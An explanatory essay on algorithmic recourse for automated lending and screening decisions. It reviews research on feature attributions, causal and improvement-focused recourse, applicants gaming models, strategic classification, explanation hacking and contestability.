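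A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to that feature, including their knock-on effects, that would lead to approval. In a made-up example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0. A feature is responsive if its score is above zero.

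They then trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the top four features for each rejected applicant, matching the number of reasons the US consumer finance regulator recommends. The last two columns of the table show how often none of the listed features was responsive, first for ordinary SHAP and then for a version restricted to features that people can change. XGBoost combines many decision trees.

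| Dataset and model | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No recourse | SHAP: no responsive feature | Restricted SHAP: no responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| Home equity credit, XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
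| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 43.3% | 30.6% |

LIME did worse than SHAP in four of the six cases, with failure rates from 41.8% to 100%.

This is only partly due to the attributions. In the first row, 59% of rejected applicants could not have succeeded by changing any single feature, so no list could have included one that worked. It is fairer to judge SHAP against the 41.0% who could have. SHAP gave a responsive feature to 22.7% of all rejected applicants, a little over half of that group. In the German dataset, only 9 of the 36 features can change. With logistic regression, nearly three-quarters of rejected applicants in that dataset could still have succeeded with one change, but SHAP gave a responsive feature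 to none of them.

This result is the clearest measured conflict between reporting which features counted and reporting which changes would help, but the attributions are not false. A feature can count heavily against someone compared with the average applicant, even if no feasible change to it would get them over the threshold. The responsiveness score is also faithful to the model, because computing it means running the model on altered applications. Knowledge of the world only determines which alterations to try. Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are indisputably impossible, such as getting younger, so real applicants probably have fewer options than the table shows.

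Naming a responsive feature can still mislead an applicant if the letter doesn't say how far to change it, or in which direction. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with finer-grained numbers, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would bring approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval through a change in income only by earning at least 581 less.

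### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that any explanation picking out a few features relies on assumptions about the applicant's life.

An explanation that lists only feature changes assumes that each change corresponds to a clear action. An applicant who reads that a higher income would help might look for a better-paid job. But if time with the same employer also counts in the applicant's favor, changing jobs resets that feature, and the bank may refuse again. Waiting for a raise improves both features, so a smaller increase in income might be enough. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action can change several features directly, and leave such cases to later work.

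Another assumption is that the training data show how hard different changes are. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two could advise the same person differently. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for that person. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object similarly to treating debt and savings accounts as actionable. Someone with a large, high-interest student loan may never be able to pay it down, and an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open an account. A person may also be able to make either of two changes but not both, such as studying for a master's degree and working overtime to clear a debt. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that methods that learn an applicant's limits only by revising their advice may first recommend changes the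 applicant can't make.

The advice also assumes the loan is the applicant's only concern. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to keep their current job because a bank rewards long employment.

Finally, Barocas and colleagues point out that such advice assumes that the model is stable, that its decision is a simple yes or no, and that moving a feature in the recommended direction always brings the applicant closer to approval. On the last point, they doubt that a real credit model would be allowed to reward people for earning less, and the one in Cheon and colleagues' example was indeed built for research. The yes-or-no assumption matters more in practice, because lenders also set interest rates. An applicant might follow advice that leads to an expensive loan without learning that different changes would have led to a cheaper one. As for stability,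 Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) note in *Setting the Right Expectations* that when loans are limited, competition from other applicants can raise the threshold before someone reapplies.

A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. The lender would also have to choose what to recommend on the applicant's behalf, and might choose whatever makes it the most profit. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law might require them to act in the applicant's interest, as lawyers must for their clients.

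### Reasons that the advice leaves out

Their most serious charge is that choosing reasons because they are easy to change can hide the ones that nobody can change. To see how, suppose the bank in the loan example also subtracted $40,000 from the total of anyone over 60. An older applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $35,000 would have a total of

75,000 + 5 × 35,000 − 40,000 = 210,000,

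which is $15,000 too low. The bank could truthfully say that another $3,000 in the account would have been enough. But without the deduction the total would have been $250,000, well over the threshold. The applicant would come away thinking that they had saved too little, when the bank would have approved the same finances in a younger person.

Barocas and colleagues note that this is especially troubling in United States credit law, where the duty to give reasons comes from an anti-discrimination statute. Cheon and colleagues would leave discrimination to other tools, such as audits. An audit can reveal a pattern, but it doesn't give this applicant the fact they would need to object. The criticism is therefore strong against giving only the easiest action, but much weaker if the bank also discloses the deduction.

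### When there is no recourse

An accurate model can leave some applicants with no way to change its decision, even if nobody intended this. Cheon and colleagues give an invented dataset with two features, whether someone is at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Only 20 of the 70 older people repaid their loans, and most did not repay whether or not they had the savings. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone aged 60 or over, and no amount of saving would change an older applicant's prediction.

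Decision-makers can check whether a model gives applicants predictions they can't change. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing the model at every point an applicant could reach by their own actions. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for whole regions of possible applicants who would all receive such a prediction, which can reveal the problem before any of them apply.

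Once the bank knows, it has to decide what to tell the applicant. Cheon and colleagues suggest that it could withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator, since a list of reasons would falsely imply that the applicant can do something. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would tell the applicant. When even the easiest route would demand too much, their sample letter says that recourse does not seem feasible, describes that route anyway, and warns that it may be too burdensome. They worry that recommending something extreme, such as risky eye surgery for a would-be pilot, could lead people to blame themselves for not doing it. They add that many such letters would be a sign that the system itself needs reform.

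It seems better to tell applicants when nothing they can do would change the prediction, because saying nothing would leave the people with the fewest options the least informed. Advice is no use to them, but they have a strong interest in knowing which feature fixed the prediction, so they can challenge its use and stop wasting effort on this lender.

### Actions that work for the wrong reason

Causal recourse can still recommend gaming, because neither optimisation problem includes repayment, the target Y. Karimi and colleagues' framework can represent a deposit borrowed from family as an action that adds to the balance while the applicant keeps saving as before, but it compares that deposit with the raise only by cost.

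In their simulation, getting the raise counted as easier than borrowing the deposit, but only because of how they scaled the two features. For an applicant with a relative willing to lend the deposit, a more realistic measure of difficulty would rank borrowing as easier. Personalising the advice, which would answer several of the objections above, can therefore make gaming more likely.

Gaming is not always wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that it may be justified when the selection process is unfair, as when a Black job-seeker changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously. The borrowed deposit is harder to defend, because it could leave the applicant with two debts and no better able to pay them. Ustun and colleagues themselves warn that showing applicants who are likely to default how to change only the prediction may harm them. They suggest listing the actions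 that would lead to approval and keeping only those that are also likely to change the true outcome. This requires evidence about what makes people repay.

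## The case for advice that improves the applicant's real situation

The third position is that advice should aim to change the target Y and let acceptance follow. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) gives the example of patients who check their stroke risk with an online tool and want to know how to lower it. A lower reading is no use to a patient whose risk stays the same. For a rejected borrower, however, the loan is worth having even if the bank was wrong to approve it, so the position needs more defence in lending than in medicine.

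König and colleagues introduce their method, improvement-focused recourse, with the example of a hospital that admits only visitors whom a model predicts to be free of Covid. The model uses vaccination, which helps prevent infection, and symptoms, which result from it. In their simulated data, 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are Covid-free, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The trained model admits everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not. Getting vaccinated takes five times as much effort as suppressing symptoms, so causal recourse recommends that rejected visitors suppress their symptoms, for example with cough drops. The hospital then admits them, although they are as likely to be infected as before. Among those who follow the advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%.

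### The dilemma about guarantees

People who follow advice need assurance that it will still count when they reapply. König and colleagues argue that advice should therefore either stay valid indefinitely or carry a clear expiry date, and that this creates a problem for a decision-maker who recommends gaming. If the hospital promises to honour its advice about cough drops, it makes what they call a "binding commitment to misclassification", because it has to admit people it knows are probably infected. If it promises nothing, a newer model may reject visitors who followed the advice. When König and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture of the original data and data from people who had followed the advice, the new model rejected every unvaccinated person, whatever their symptoms.

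They argue that advice that improves the target avoids the dilemma, because any accurate model will accept applicants who follow it. The hospital can promise to admit people who get vaccinated without committing itself to mistaken admissions.

An expiry date makes the dilemma less severe. A bank that honours its advice for six months commits itself to a limited number of bad loans, and might accept them to keep its word. Applicants who improve may still be rejected, because competition for limited places can raise the threshold even if the scoring model stays the same. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies the case where the threshold rises because many applicants follow the advice, and proposes choosing together who receives a recommendation and what score each recipient should aim for. In experiments, personalised target scores meant that more of the advice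 could still lead to acceptance, but following it took more effort.

### Why improvement comes first

One compromise is to recommend only actions that lead to both acceptance and improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) proposed this in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, but dropped the acceptance requirement a year later. The requirement is redundant if improvement already guarantees acceptance. Otherwise, it rules out actions that would help the applicant, and that may take less effort, only because the model would still reject the applicant after they improved. They concluded that the decision-maker should fix this problem instead of withholding the option.

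This argument is persuasive if the decision-maker fixes the model. Otherwise an applicant could improve, reapply and still be refused the loan. The method therefore has to show how improvement leads to acceptance.

### How the method works

For each action a that an applicant could take, the method estimates γ(a), the probability that Y will be favourable afterwards. The individual version is

γ_ind(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x),

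where x is the applicant's current data and do(a) means that the applicant carries out the action. It requires a complete structural causal model that includes Y as well as the features. In the loan example, someone would have to add an equation for repayment. The calculation follows the same three steps as causal recourse (infer the unobserved factors, carry out the action, recalculate its effects), but the effects now include Y. Because nobody has observed the applicant's current Y, the method infers the unobserved factors once on the assumption that Y is favourable and once on the assumption that it isn't, and weights the results by how probable each is given x. Over many simulated cases, γ is the share in which Y turns out favourable after the action.

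The subgroup version needs only the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, together with data for estimating how strongly they do so. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences two or more of the variables. It is

γ_sub(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x_G),

where x_G contains only the features that the action does not affect. It thus averages over people who share those features with the applicant.

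The Covid example shows the difference. In its equations, a hidden factor reverses the usual result for 9% of people, so that they are well without the vaccine and infected with it. (This is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Take an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms. The probability that this person is free of Covid is

(0.09 × 0.05) / (0.09 × 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.95) ≈ 0.005.

The visitor is almost certainly infected, and so almost certainly not one of the 9%, which is why the individual version gives vaccination a 99.5% chance of success. The subgroup version can't use the symptoms, because vaccination affects them, so it gives the population figure of 91%. Cough drops leave the chance of success at 0.5%.

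The recommendation is the solution to

minimise cost(a, x) subject to γ(a) ≥ γ_min,

where γ_min is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The prediction Ŷ appears nowhere in this problem. Because every action has a cost and only actions on causes can change Y, the cheapest solution never includes an effect variable. It will never recommend cough drops, however cheap they are.

Sorting features into causes and effects can still be too crude. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observable feature through something unobserved, which may or may not affect the target. An applicant told to "raise your balance", for example, could save money or borrow it from a relative, so advice meant to bring about real improvement has to name the action as well as the feature.

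### From improvement to acceptance

König and colleagues prove that a model that uses effect variables can still predict accurately for applicants who act on causes. Suppose a candidate for a programming job gains experience and becomes a better programmer. The candidate's GitHub activity will probably rise too, and it will still be a sign of skill, as it was in the training data. Activity generated by a script would not be. Provided there are no hidden common causes, acting on causes leaves the relationship between Y and the model's features unchanged. The best possible model of the original data therefore stays accurate, and its average score in the subgroup after the action equals γ_sub.

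The individual version draws on the applicant's earlier data, but a standard model uses only the new application. König and colleagues therefore propose a special model for returning applicants that also uses their earlier data and what they did in between. In their experiments, however, the standard model reliably accepted these applicants.

A short argument turns the average score into a guarantee. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the probability of acceptance after the action. Accepted applicants score at most 1 and rejected applicants at most t, so the average score γ can't exceed η × 1 + (1 − η) × t. Rearranging gives

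η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

If an applicant has a 95% chance of improving (γ = 0.95) and the decision-maker's acceptance threshold is t = 0.5, the applicant's chance of acceptance is at least (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9. A stricter decision-maker weakens this guarantee, so with a threshold of 0.8 the same applicant's chance is at least (0.95 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75. If γ is no higher than the threshold, there is no guarantee.

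In the subgroup version, the figure describes a group, such as people who share the applicant's zip code, and König and colleagues would tell applicants which group it is. The figure also depends on applicants still resembling people in the training data after they follow the advice. If few people in that data have the applicants' new combination of features, the model may not score the applicants correctly.

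### What the experiments found

König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people on each. Two datasets are artificial and have three features, all of which cause Y in one dataset, while one is an effect of Y in the other. The remaining two imitate programmer hiring and Covid screening. The table gives results for the individual versions of causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse at a confidence level of 95%. A refitted model is one retrained on the same data, with similar accuracy.

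| Dataset | Advice | Improved | Accepted by original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Causes and an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
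| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Hiring | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the hiring data, experience and education determine whether someone is a senior-level programmer, which affects GitHub measures such as the number of programming languages used. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only that candidates polish their GitHub profiles, for example by adding commits (saved changes to code). Almost everyone who did so was accepted but remained unqualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

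Gaming explains only part of the low improvement rates. In the first dataset there is nothing to game, yet only about half of those who followed causal recourse improved. That method targets a score just above the threshold of 0.5, and someone with an accurate score of 0.5 has an even chance of a favourable Y. Part of the advantage of improvement-focused recourse therefore comes from requiring a larger change. König and colleagues note that causal recourse could also be adapted to produce improvement by restricting it to actions on causes.

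The conclusion that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow acceptance-focused advice is stronger than the refit results support. Refitted models accepted between 60% and 76% of these people on three datasets, and practically everyone on the Covid data, even though nobody there had improved. Retraining on the same data can't reveal that people have begun to game the model. In 2025, König and colleagues took up a harder test, which is to train on the people who followed the advice.

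The subgroup version's confidence level overstated rejected applicants' chances of improving. On the Covid data, 61% improved when the target was 75%, and 90% when it was 95%. The subgroup can include people the model would already have accepted, and they raise the average.

These experiments also gave the method the true causal model and used the same model to judge the results. They show how much acceptance-focused advice can miss, and that the improvement-focused method works when its assumptions hold. They don't show whether a bank could obtain such a model.

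### The cost to the applicant

The most immediate objection is that improvement usually takes more effort. In the table, improvement-focused advice requires about one and a half times as much effort as causal recourse on the artificial datasets, almost four times as much on the Covid data, and about a hundred times as much in hiring.

The hiring figure depends heavily on how the researchers measured cost. They set the cost of one step up in education or experience at 5 and of one extra commit at 0.0001, so one step equals 50,000 commits. It's hard to say whether that ratio is too high, but a degree does take more effort than writing a script to add commits. The gap also depends on the confidence level. On the dataset with one effect variable, improvement-focused advice at 75% confidence had a slightly lower cost than causal recourse (2.16 against 2.28), but the original model accepted 93%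 of those who followed it, compared with everyone who followed causal recourse.

König and colleagues accept that applicants benefit from advice that takes less effort to follow, but they argue that applicants get more from making the extra effort, because they improve and can rely on acceptance. This argument works well for applicants who value the improvement itself, as a patient values better health, but less well for a qualified programmer who lacks a degree and whose rent is due next month.

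### When gaming is reasonable

Another objection is that the method is paternalistic. The bank knows that another $5,000 in the account would bring approval, but tells the applicant to earn more because it has decided that this is better. König and colleagues (2021) consider a version of this objection, that explanations should be as faithful to the model as possible and so should reveal ways to game it. They reply that recommending gaming is bad for both sides. They would give applicants fuller explanations on request, to audit or contest the model, but offer guarantees only for advice that improves the target.

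This answers much of the objection, since declining to recommend something is different from hiding it. But applicants who don't know that a fuller explanation exists are unlikely to request one, so the bank should at least mention it.

Some applicants also have a good reason to change only the prediction, because the model is wrong about them. The 5% accuracy after the cough drops comes from visitors who had symptoms but no infection. The model had wrongly rejected them, and suppressing their symptoms corrected the decision. Similarly, someone about to start a well-paid job may be a safe borrower whom the bank's model wrongly classifies as risky. Advice to become more likely to repay doesn't address that error. They could contest the decision, but that may be slower than borrowing from a relative.

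König and colleagues also grant that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. Suppose an employer uses a model to predict which candidates will never complain about working conditions. "Improvement" would then mean becoming more docile, and a candidate who only appears docile has done nothing obviously wrong. The method assumes that a favourable Y is worth having. That is reasonable when Y is repayment or health, but in hiring the target is often vague, and an employer's standard for a good worker may not be worth meeting.

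### Repairing the model

Another option is to change the model so that gaming it no longer works. König and colleagues prefer to change the advice, because removing effect variables would make the model less accurate. But anyone who finds a way to game the model can then still use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that secrecy is a weak defence, because people learn about a rule by watching its decisions, and insiders learn first. A candidate who follows the employer's advice may spend years on a degree while a better-connected rival games the model overnight with a script. Better advice also does little when the model discourages something good. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern that a child welfare model which counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps, could lead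 families to avoid that help.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a good choice of weights can sometimes make honest effort the best strategy. Suppose a teacher grades students on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so students study.

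The condition is that students must not be able to get the same scores with less total effort by cheating and copying. Matching one hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all. If studying added only 1 point to each score, matching it would take 2/3 of an hour in all, and no weighting could induce students to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a simple weighted sum can induce any pattern of effort that some rule rewarding higher scores can induce. A bank might apply the idea by weighting the average balance over two years as well as today's balance, since steady saving raises both and a borrowed deposit barely affects the average.

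The result assumes the decision-maker knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to accept-or-reject decisions and to people who, like most applicants, only partly understand the model or the causal relationships.

Miller, Milli and Hardt prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that redesigning a model to encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. Their argument uses a hypothetical procedure that always either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose skill and contributions to open-source software are directly linked, but we don't know which causes the other. We could run the procedure with skill as the target and let people change only their contributions. If it finds a rule that raises skill, then contributing causes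 skill, and if it reports that no such rule exists, then skill causes contributing. The procedure could settle the direction of every link this way, which observational data alone generally can't do. A bank that redesigns its model to encourage improvement therefore faces much the same causal problem as one that gives improvement-focused advice.

They also show that removing effect variables isn't always necessary. A model that uses only an effect can still lead people to improve if raising the cause and effect together is easier than raising the effect alone. For example, an employer might reward open-source contributions if learning to program well were the easiest way to make contributions that count.

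*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) explains why accuracy and good incentives can conflict. In its example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive.

- Rewarding minivans helps the insurer predict accidents, because careful parents often drive them. But a customer who buys one for the discount doesn't become a safer driver.
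- Rewarding car ownership leads some customers to buy a new car and drive more carefully to protect it. But it misprices people who already had a car and whose driving hasn't changed.
- Rewarding a motorcycle licence reflects a true cause, since riders understand how motorcyclists behave on the road. But learning to ride also makes these customers more reckless, and they have more accidents overall.

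The last case is also a warning about improvement-focused advice, because acting on a genuine cause can do harm through side effects that the causal model leaves out. The conflict arises because the insurer can't see some of the features that matter, including defensive driving. If it could see them all, one rule would predict accurately, encourage safer driving and describe the true causes.

Shavit and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require knowing the causes in advance. The decision-maker experiments by publishing a series of rules, each rewarding a different feature, and observes how people respond and what happens to them. For a model with d visible features, d + 1 rounds are enough to find a rule that comes close to producing the best outcomes, under their assumptions about how people respond. The method suits outcomes that appear quickly, so it would be slow for a 25-year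 mortgage. In the meantime, a bank would be making less accurate decisions about real applicants, using rules it expects to be poor.

More recent work combines the two approaches. Avasarala and colleagues choose the model and the advice together, accounting for how the advice will change applicants' features and their true outcomes. On semi-synthetic and real credit data, this produced models that gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect the outcome. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) simulates populations of institutions and users. When some institutions offered recourse and checked for cheating, most simulations ended with users improving. But when nearly all institutions were lax, users went back to faking because they could still gain acceptance with less effort.

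This suggests that improvement-focused advice works best when the decision-maker also makes gaming harder, for instance by checking where a deposit came from. In 2021, König and colleagues recommended that decision-makers try to observe causes instead of relying on effects. They noted that if a model could predict accurately from causes alone, an explanation of the model and advice about the world would converge. But in Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks, models restricted to causal features were always less accurate, which suggests that decision-makers will usually have to give up some accuracy to achieve that convergence.

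## The case for separating reasons from recommendations

On the fourth position, the dispute persists because people expect one statement to serve two purposes. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations could help applicants both contest a refusal and get a different result next time. But contesting a refusal is an attempt to change a decision the bank has already made, while recourse is meant to change a future one. Huang and Grote argue that the two also start from opposite assumptions. An applicant who asks for advice assumes that the refusal was sound and that the bank is willing to help, while one who contests the refusal suspects a mistake that the bank may not want anyone to find.

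Applicants tend to need different facts to contest a refusal than to win approval later. An objection about discrimination usually concerns race, sex or age, which applicants can't change at will, while advice has to concern something they can change. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes. That will be true of most refusals, but it is a little too strong as a general claim, as one of their own examples shows. A mortgage applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her if her debts had been below a certain share of her income. If they are already below it, she has found an error in the bank's records, and if they aren't, she knows how far she has to reduce them.

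### Audit and advice

In 2021, König and colleagues proposed that explanations and recommendations should meet different standards. People who audit or contest a model need explanations that are as faithful to it as possible. Recommendations should be more selective, leave out what the applicant can't change, and be faithful to the process that produces the real outcome.

Their later paper on improvement-focused recourse gives the example of an event organiser who refuses someone entry because a model predicts a high risk of Covid. The model has linked risk to the person's country of origin, but only because country is associated with the type of vaccine people received. Advice to get vaccinated may be excellent, but it doesn't reveal that the person's origin counted against them. König and colleagues would therefore also tell the person that the predicted risk would have been lower for someone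 from a different country. The person can't change where they come from, but they can object to the model's use of it. They might also be able to show that the link doesn't apply to them because they had a different vaccine from most people from their country.

König and colleagues describe this as a difference in focus and accept that the two aims sometimes coincide. For example, a successful challenge can itself get someone into the event.

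### Recourse as a recommendation

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, make the stronger claim that recourse is not a kind of explanation at all. They argue that each can occur without the other. "You would have got the loan if you were younger" explains a refusal without offering recourse. "You would have got the loan if you had less debt" offers recourse but explains the refusal badly if age counted far more. Even when one sentence does both, being a good explanation isn't what makes it good advice, because an explanation succeeds if the applicant comes to understand the decision, while a recommendation succeeds if it picks out, from many possible actions, the ones that suit that applicant.

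One could reply that any true counterfactual explains a decision at least a little. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, answer that the understanding worth having is of what the decision mainly depended on. Whichever view of explanation is right, a bank that has given advice may still owe the reasons for its decision.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien judge recommendations using the capability approach, the economist Amartya Sen's theory of well-being. It assesses people's lives by their capabilities, meaning their real freedom to do and be various things. Someone who could cycle to work but takes the bus still has the capability to cycle. Equal resources don't give people equal capabilities, because disability, discrimination and other circumstances affect what each person can do with those resources. By this standard, an applicant has recourse only if they could really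 carry out the recommended action.

A lender rarely knows enough about an applicant to be sure of that, so it would have to offer several options that differ in how long they take and what resources they need. For the applicant in the loan example who is $25,000 short, these might be a raise of $10,000, an extra $200 of savings a month for 25 months, or a raise of $4,000 together with $3,000 of extra savings. Each adds $25,000 to the total, but they suit people in different circumstances. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien report that only 16 of the 60 recourse methods in one survey tried to produce varied advice, and most measured variety by the numerical distance between counterfactuals, which could yield three versions of the same plan.

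The lender would also have to avoid overwhelming people with options and test whether applicants can carry out the advice. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are wary of letting the lender leave out an action because it is too hard, since applicants may then think they have fewer options than they do. They add that if advice is much harder for one group to follow, this may be a sign of discrimination.

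Separating reasons from recommendations does not settle what recommendations should aim at. König and colleagues want them to improve the target Y. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think gaming is not a problem for the applicant, because it helps people get what they value, and they regard reasons to prevent it as external to the applicant's interests. But they also ask which recommendations would most improve people's lives, and gaming can do badly by that standard when it leaves the applicant deeper in debt, as with the borrowed deposit.

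### Misleading people with true statements

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh coined "explanation hacking" by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of their data until one gives a statistically significant result. Explanation hacking is a search through counterfactuals for one that suits the searcher. The argument that it can mislead people has four premises:

- A decision has many true counterfactuals, sometimes thousands.
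- Nobody can report them all, so someone has to choose, and that is usually the decision-maker.
- Choosing the actionable ones excludes fixed features such as age, even if those mattered most.
- Applicants take the counterfactual they receive for the main reason.

If these premises hold, a bank can say only true things and still leave applicants with a false belief about why it refused them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example is a 65-year-old who would have received a loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. Age weighed most in the decision, but a bank that gives only actionable explanations would mention only the debt and income.

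They also argue that such explanations can shift responsibility onto the applicant. They imagine a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. Perhaps the fire would not have spread if the tenants had owned no furniture and installed several indoor fountains, but a landlord who offered this as the explanation would be blaming the tenants.

The premises largely hold even for the simple model in the loan example. The applicant is over 60, with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $35,000, and the bank deducts $40,000 from the applicant's total for age. The bank would have approved the application if the balance had been $3,000 higher, the salary $15,000 higher, or the applicant under 60. A rule that allows only actionable counterfactuals removes only the last of these. Whether the applicant would then mistake the low balance for the main reason is a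 question about psychology, but a letter headed "reasons for our decision" would make that mistake more likely.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want decision-makers always to explain the core reasons for a decision and to give any advice separately, labeled as a recommendation. They also suggest that designers of explanation methods should commit in advance to how they will select counterfactuals, much as scientists register a study's methods before running it. They admit they have no technique for identifying the core reasons.

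The loan example shows why this is difficult. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are over 60, that the average salary is $75,000 and that the average balance is $45,000. Interventional Shapley scores, which compare the applicant with the average, are then

age: −40,000 × (1 − 0.2) = −32,000

balance: 5 × (35,000 − 45,000) = −50,000.

The main reason is now the balance. If the average balance were $30,000, the applicant's balance would count in their favour (by 25,000) and the main reason would be age. Yet the bank would treat this applicant the same way in both cases, and would approve a younger person with the same finances.

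Huang and Grote therefore think that a main reason is not enough for contestation. An applicant should be able to challenge a refusal if changing only a feature the bank had no right to use would have reversed it, even if many other changes would have reversed it too. Checking for this can take a lot of work, because suspect features may have to be changed together. A model might reject a Black woman but accept her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Three suspect features give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

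They propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a caseworker. The number is limited because repeated queries can expose private data or let someone copy the model. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object to live exploration of counterfactuals because it makes a convenient one easier to find. That objection is good when a bank is looking for a flattering explanation, but weaker when an applicant is looking for an improper use of age. The applicant claims only that a different age could change the outcome, and other true counterfactuals don't refute that.

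### Whether faithful explanations help people contest decisions

The proposed division assumes that explanations faithful to the model help people contest its decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), two of whom helped propose the division, have since shown that this benefit is limited. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, they ask when an explanation proves that a decision was wrong by the decision-maker's own standards.

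Suppose the bank's policy is to lend to anyone whose probability of repaying, given their features x, is above a threshold t. Call the true probability p(x) and the model's estimate p̂(x). The decision is correct, given those features, if p(x) and p̂(x) fall on the same side of t. Explanations describe p̂, but nobody can observe p, so applicants must rely on rules of thumb about what a sensible decision looks like. Freiesleben and colleagues generously assume that the rule of thumb is right in the case at hand, then prove how much one can infer when an explanation conflicts with it.

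| Explanation | Rule of thumb | What a conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | The model makes a wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar |
| LIME | More of this feature should never make approval less likely | The model's probability estimate is wrong for the applicant or someone similar |
| Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision | Certain facts are enough to justify the opposite decision | The model makes a wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar |

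The LIME result also requires LIME's simple model to fit the real one closely enough, and the Anchors result also requires enough nearby cases to meet both sets of conditions.

The proof for counterfactuals starts with a rejected applicant and an almost identical one whom the model approves. If both deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but this pair alone doesn't show which. In a simplified version of the paper's example, x is a single number between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. For x below 0.5, the model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is rejected, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Neither is likely enough to repay, so the model's mistake was to approve the second applicant.

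Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict of this kind in a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This is a good reason to distrust the tree, which classified about 68% of test cases correctly, compared with roughly 70% if it had approved everyone. But the conflict doesn't show that this applicant would have repaid the loan.

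The result covers three methods, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect but do not prove that other methods would do no better. A general reason to agree with them is that an explanation of a model describes p̂, but whether p̂ is wrong depends on p, which is a fact about the world.

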